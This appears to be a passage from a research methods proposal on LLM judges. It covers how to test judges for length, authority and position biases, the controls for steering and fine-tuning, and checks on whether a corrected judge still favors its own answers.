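For length and cited authorities, each pair should be tested twice, once with the cue on the better answer and once with it on the worse one. If the cue appeared only on the worse answer, a judge that had learned to distrust long answers would look robust. With both versions, the researchers could calculate λ for each pair and compare its average before and after the correction. For position, they would calculate β from the two answer orders and make the same comparison.

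The second change is to the score, because bias sensitivity counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong. In the position test, the better answer comes first in the original pair and second in the altered one. A judge that always picked the second answer would get every original pair wrong and every altered pair right, so none of its changed verdicts would count. Reporting changes in both directions, as Zhou and colleagues already do in a separate analysis, would reveal this bias.

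The benchmark is large enough to detect moderate side effects. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a judge about the same size as the steered Llama, has a sensitivity of 36.2% to length, 20.9% to cited authorities and 30.0% to position. Given the number of pairs, the margins of error are roughly 7, 5 and 4 percentage points. Comparing the two versions of the judge on the same pairs would usually make smaller changes detectable.

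A study should also compare a steered judge with the same judge steered by random vectors of the same length, and a fine-tuned judge with a version trained for just as long on pairs that don't include its own text. Without these controls, the study couldn't show whether an effect came from the self-preference correction or would have followed from any steering or retraining.

The same judge should then evaluate its own texts again under three conditions: an uninvolved model rewrites both answers in one style, another model's answer making the same claim replaces the judge's own, and the answers carry true or false authorship labels. Suppose the correction works on ordinary pairs but self-preference returns when both answers have the same style. If the judge favors its own answer over the rival's but doesn't favor the substitute as much, it is still recognizing its own work by some cue deeper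 than style. If it favors the substitute just as much, it is responding to the claim, and further training on authorship would not address the cause.
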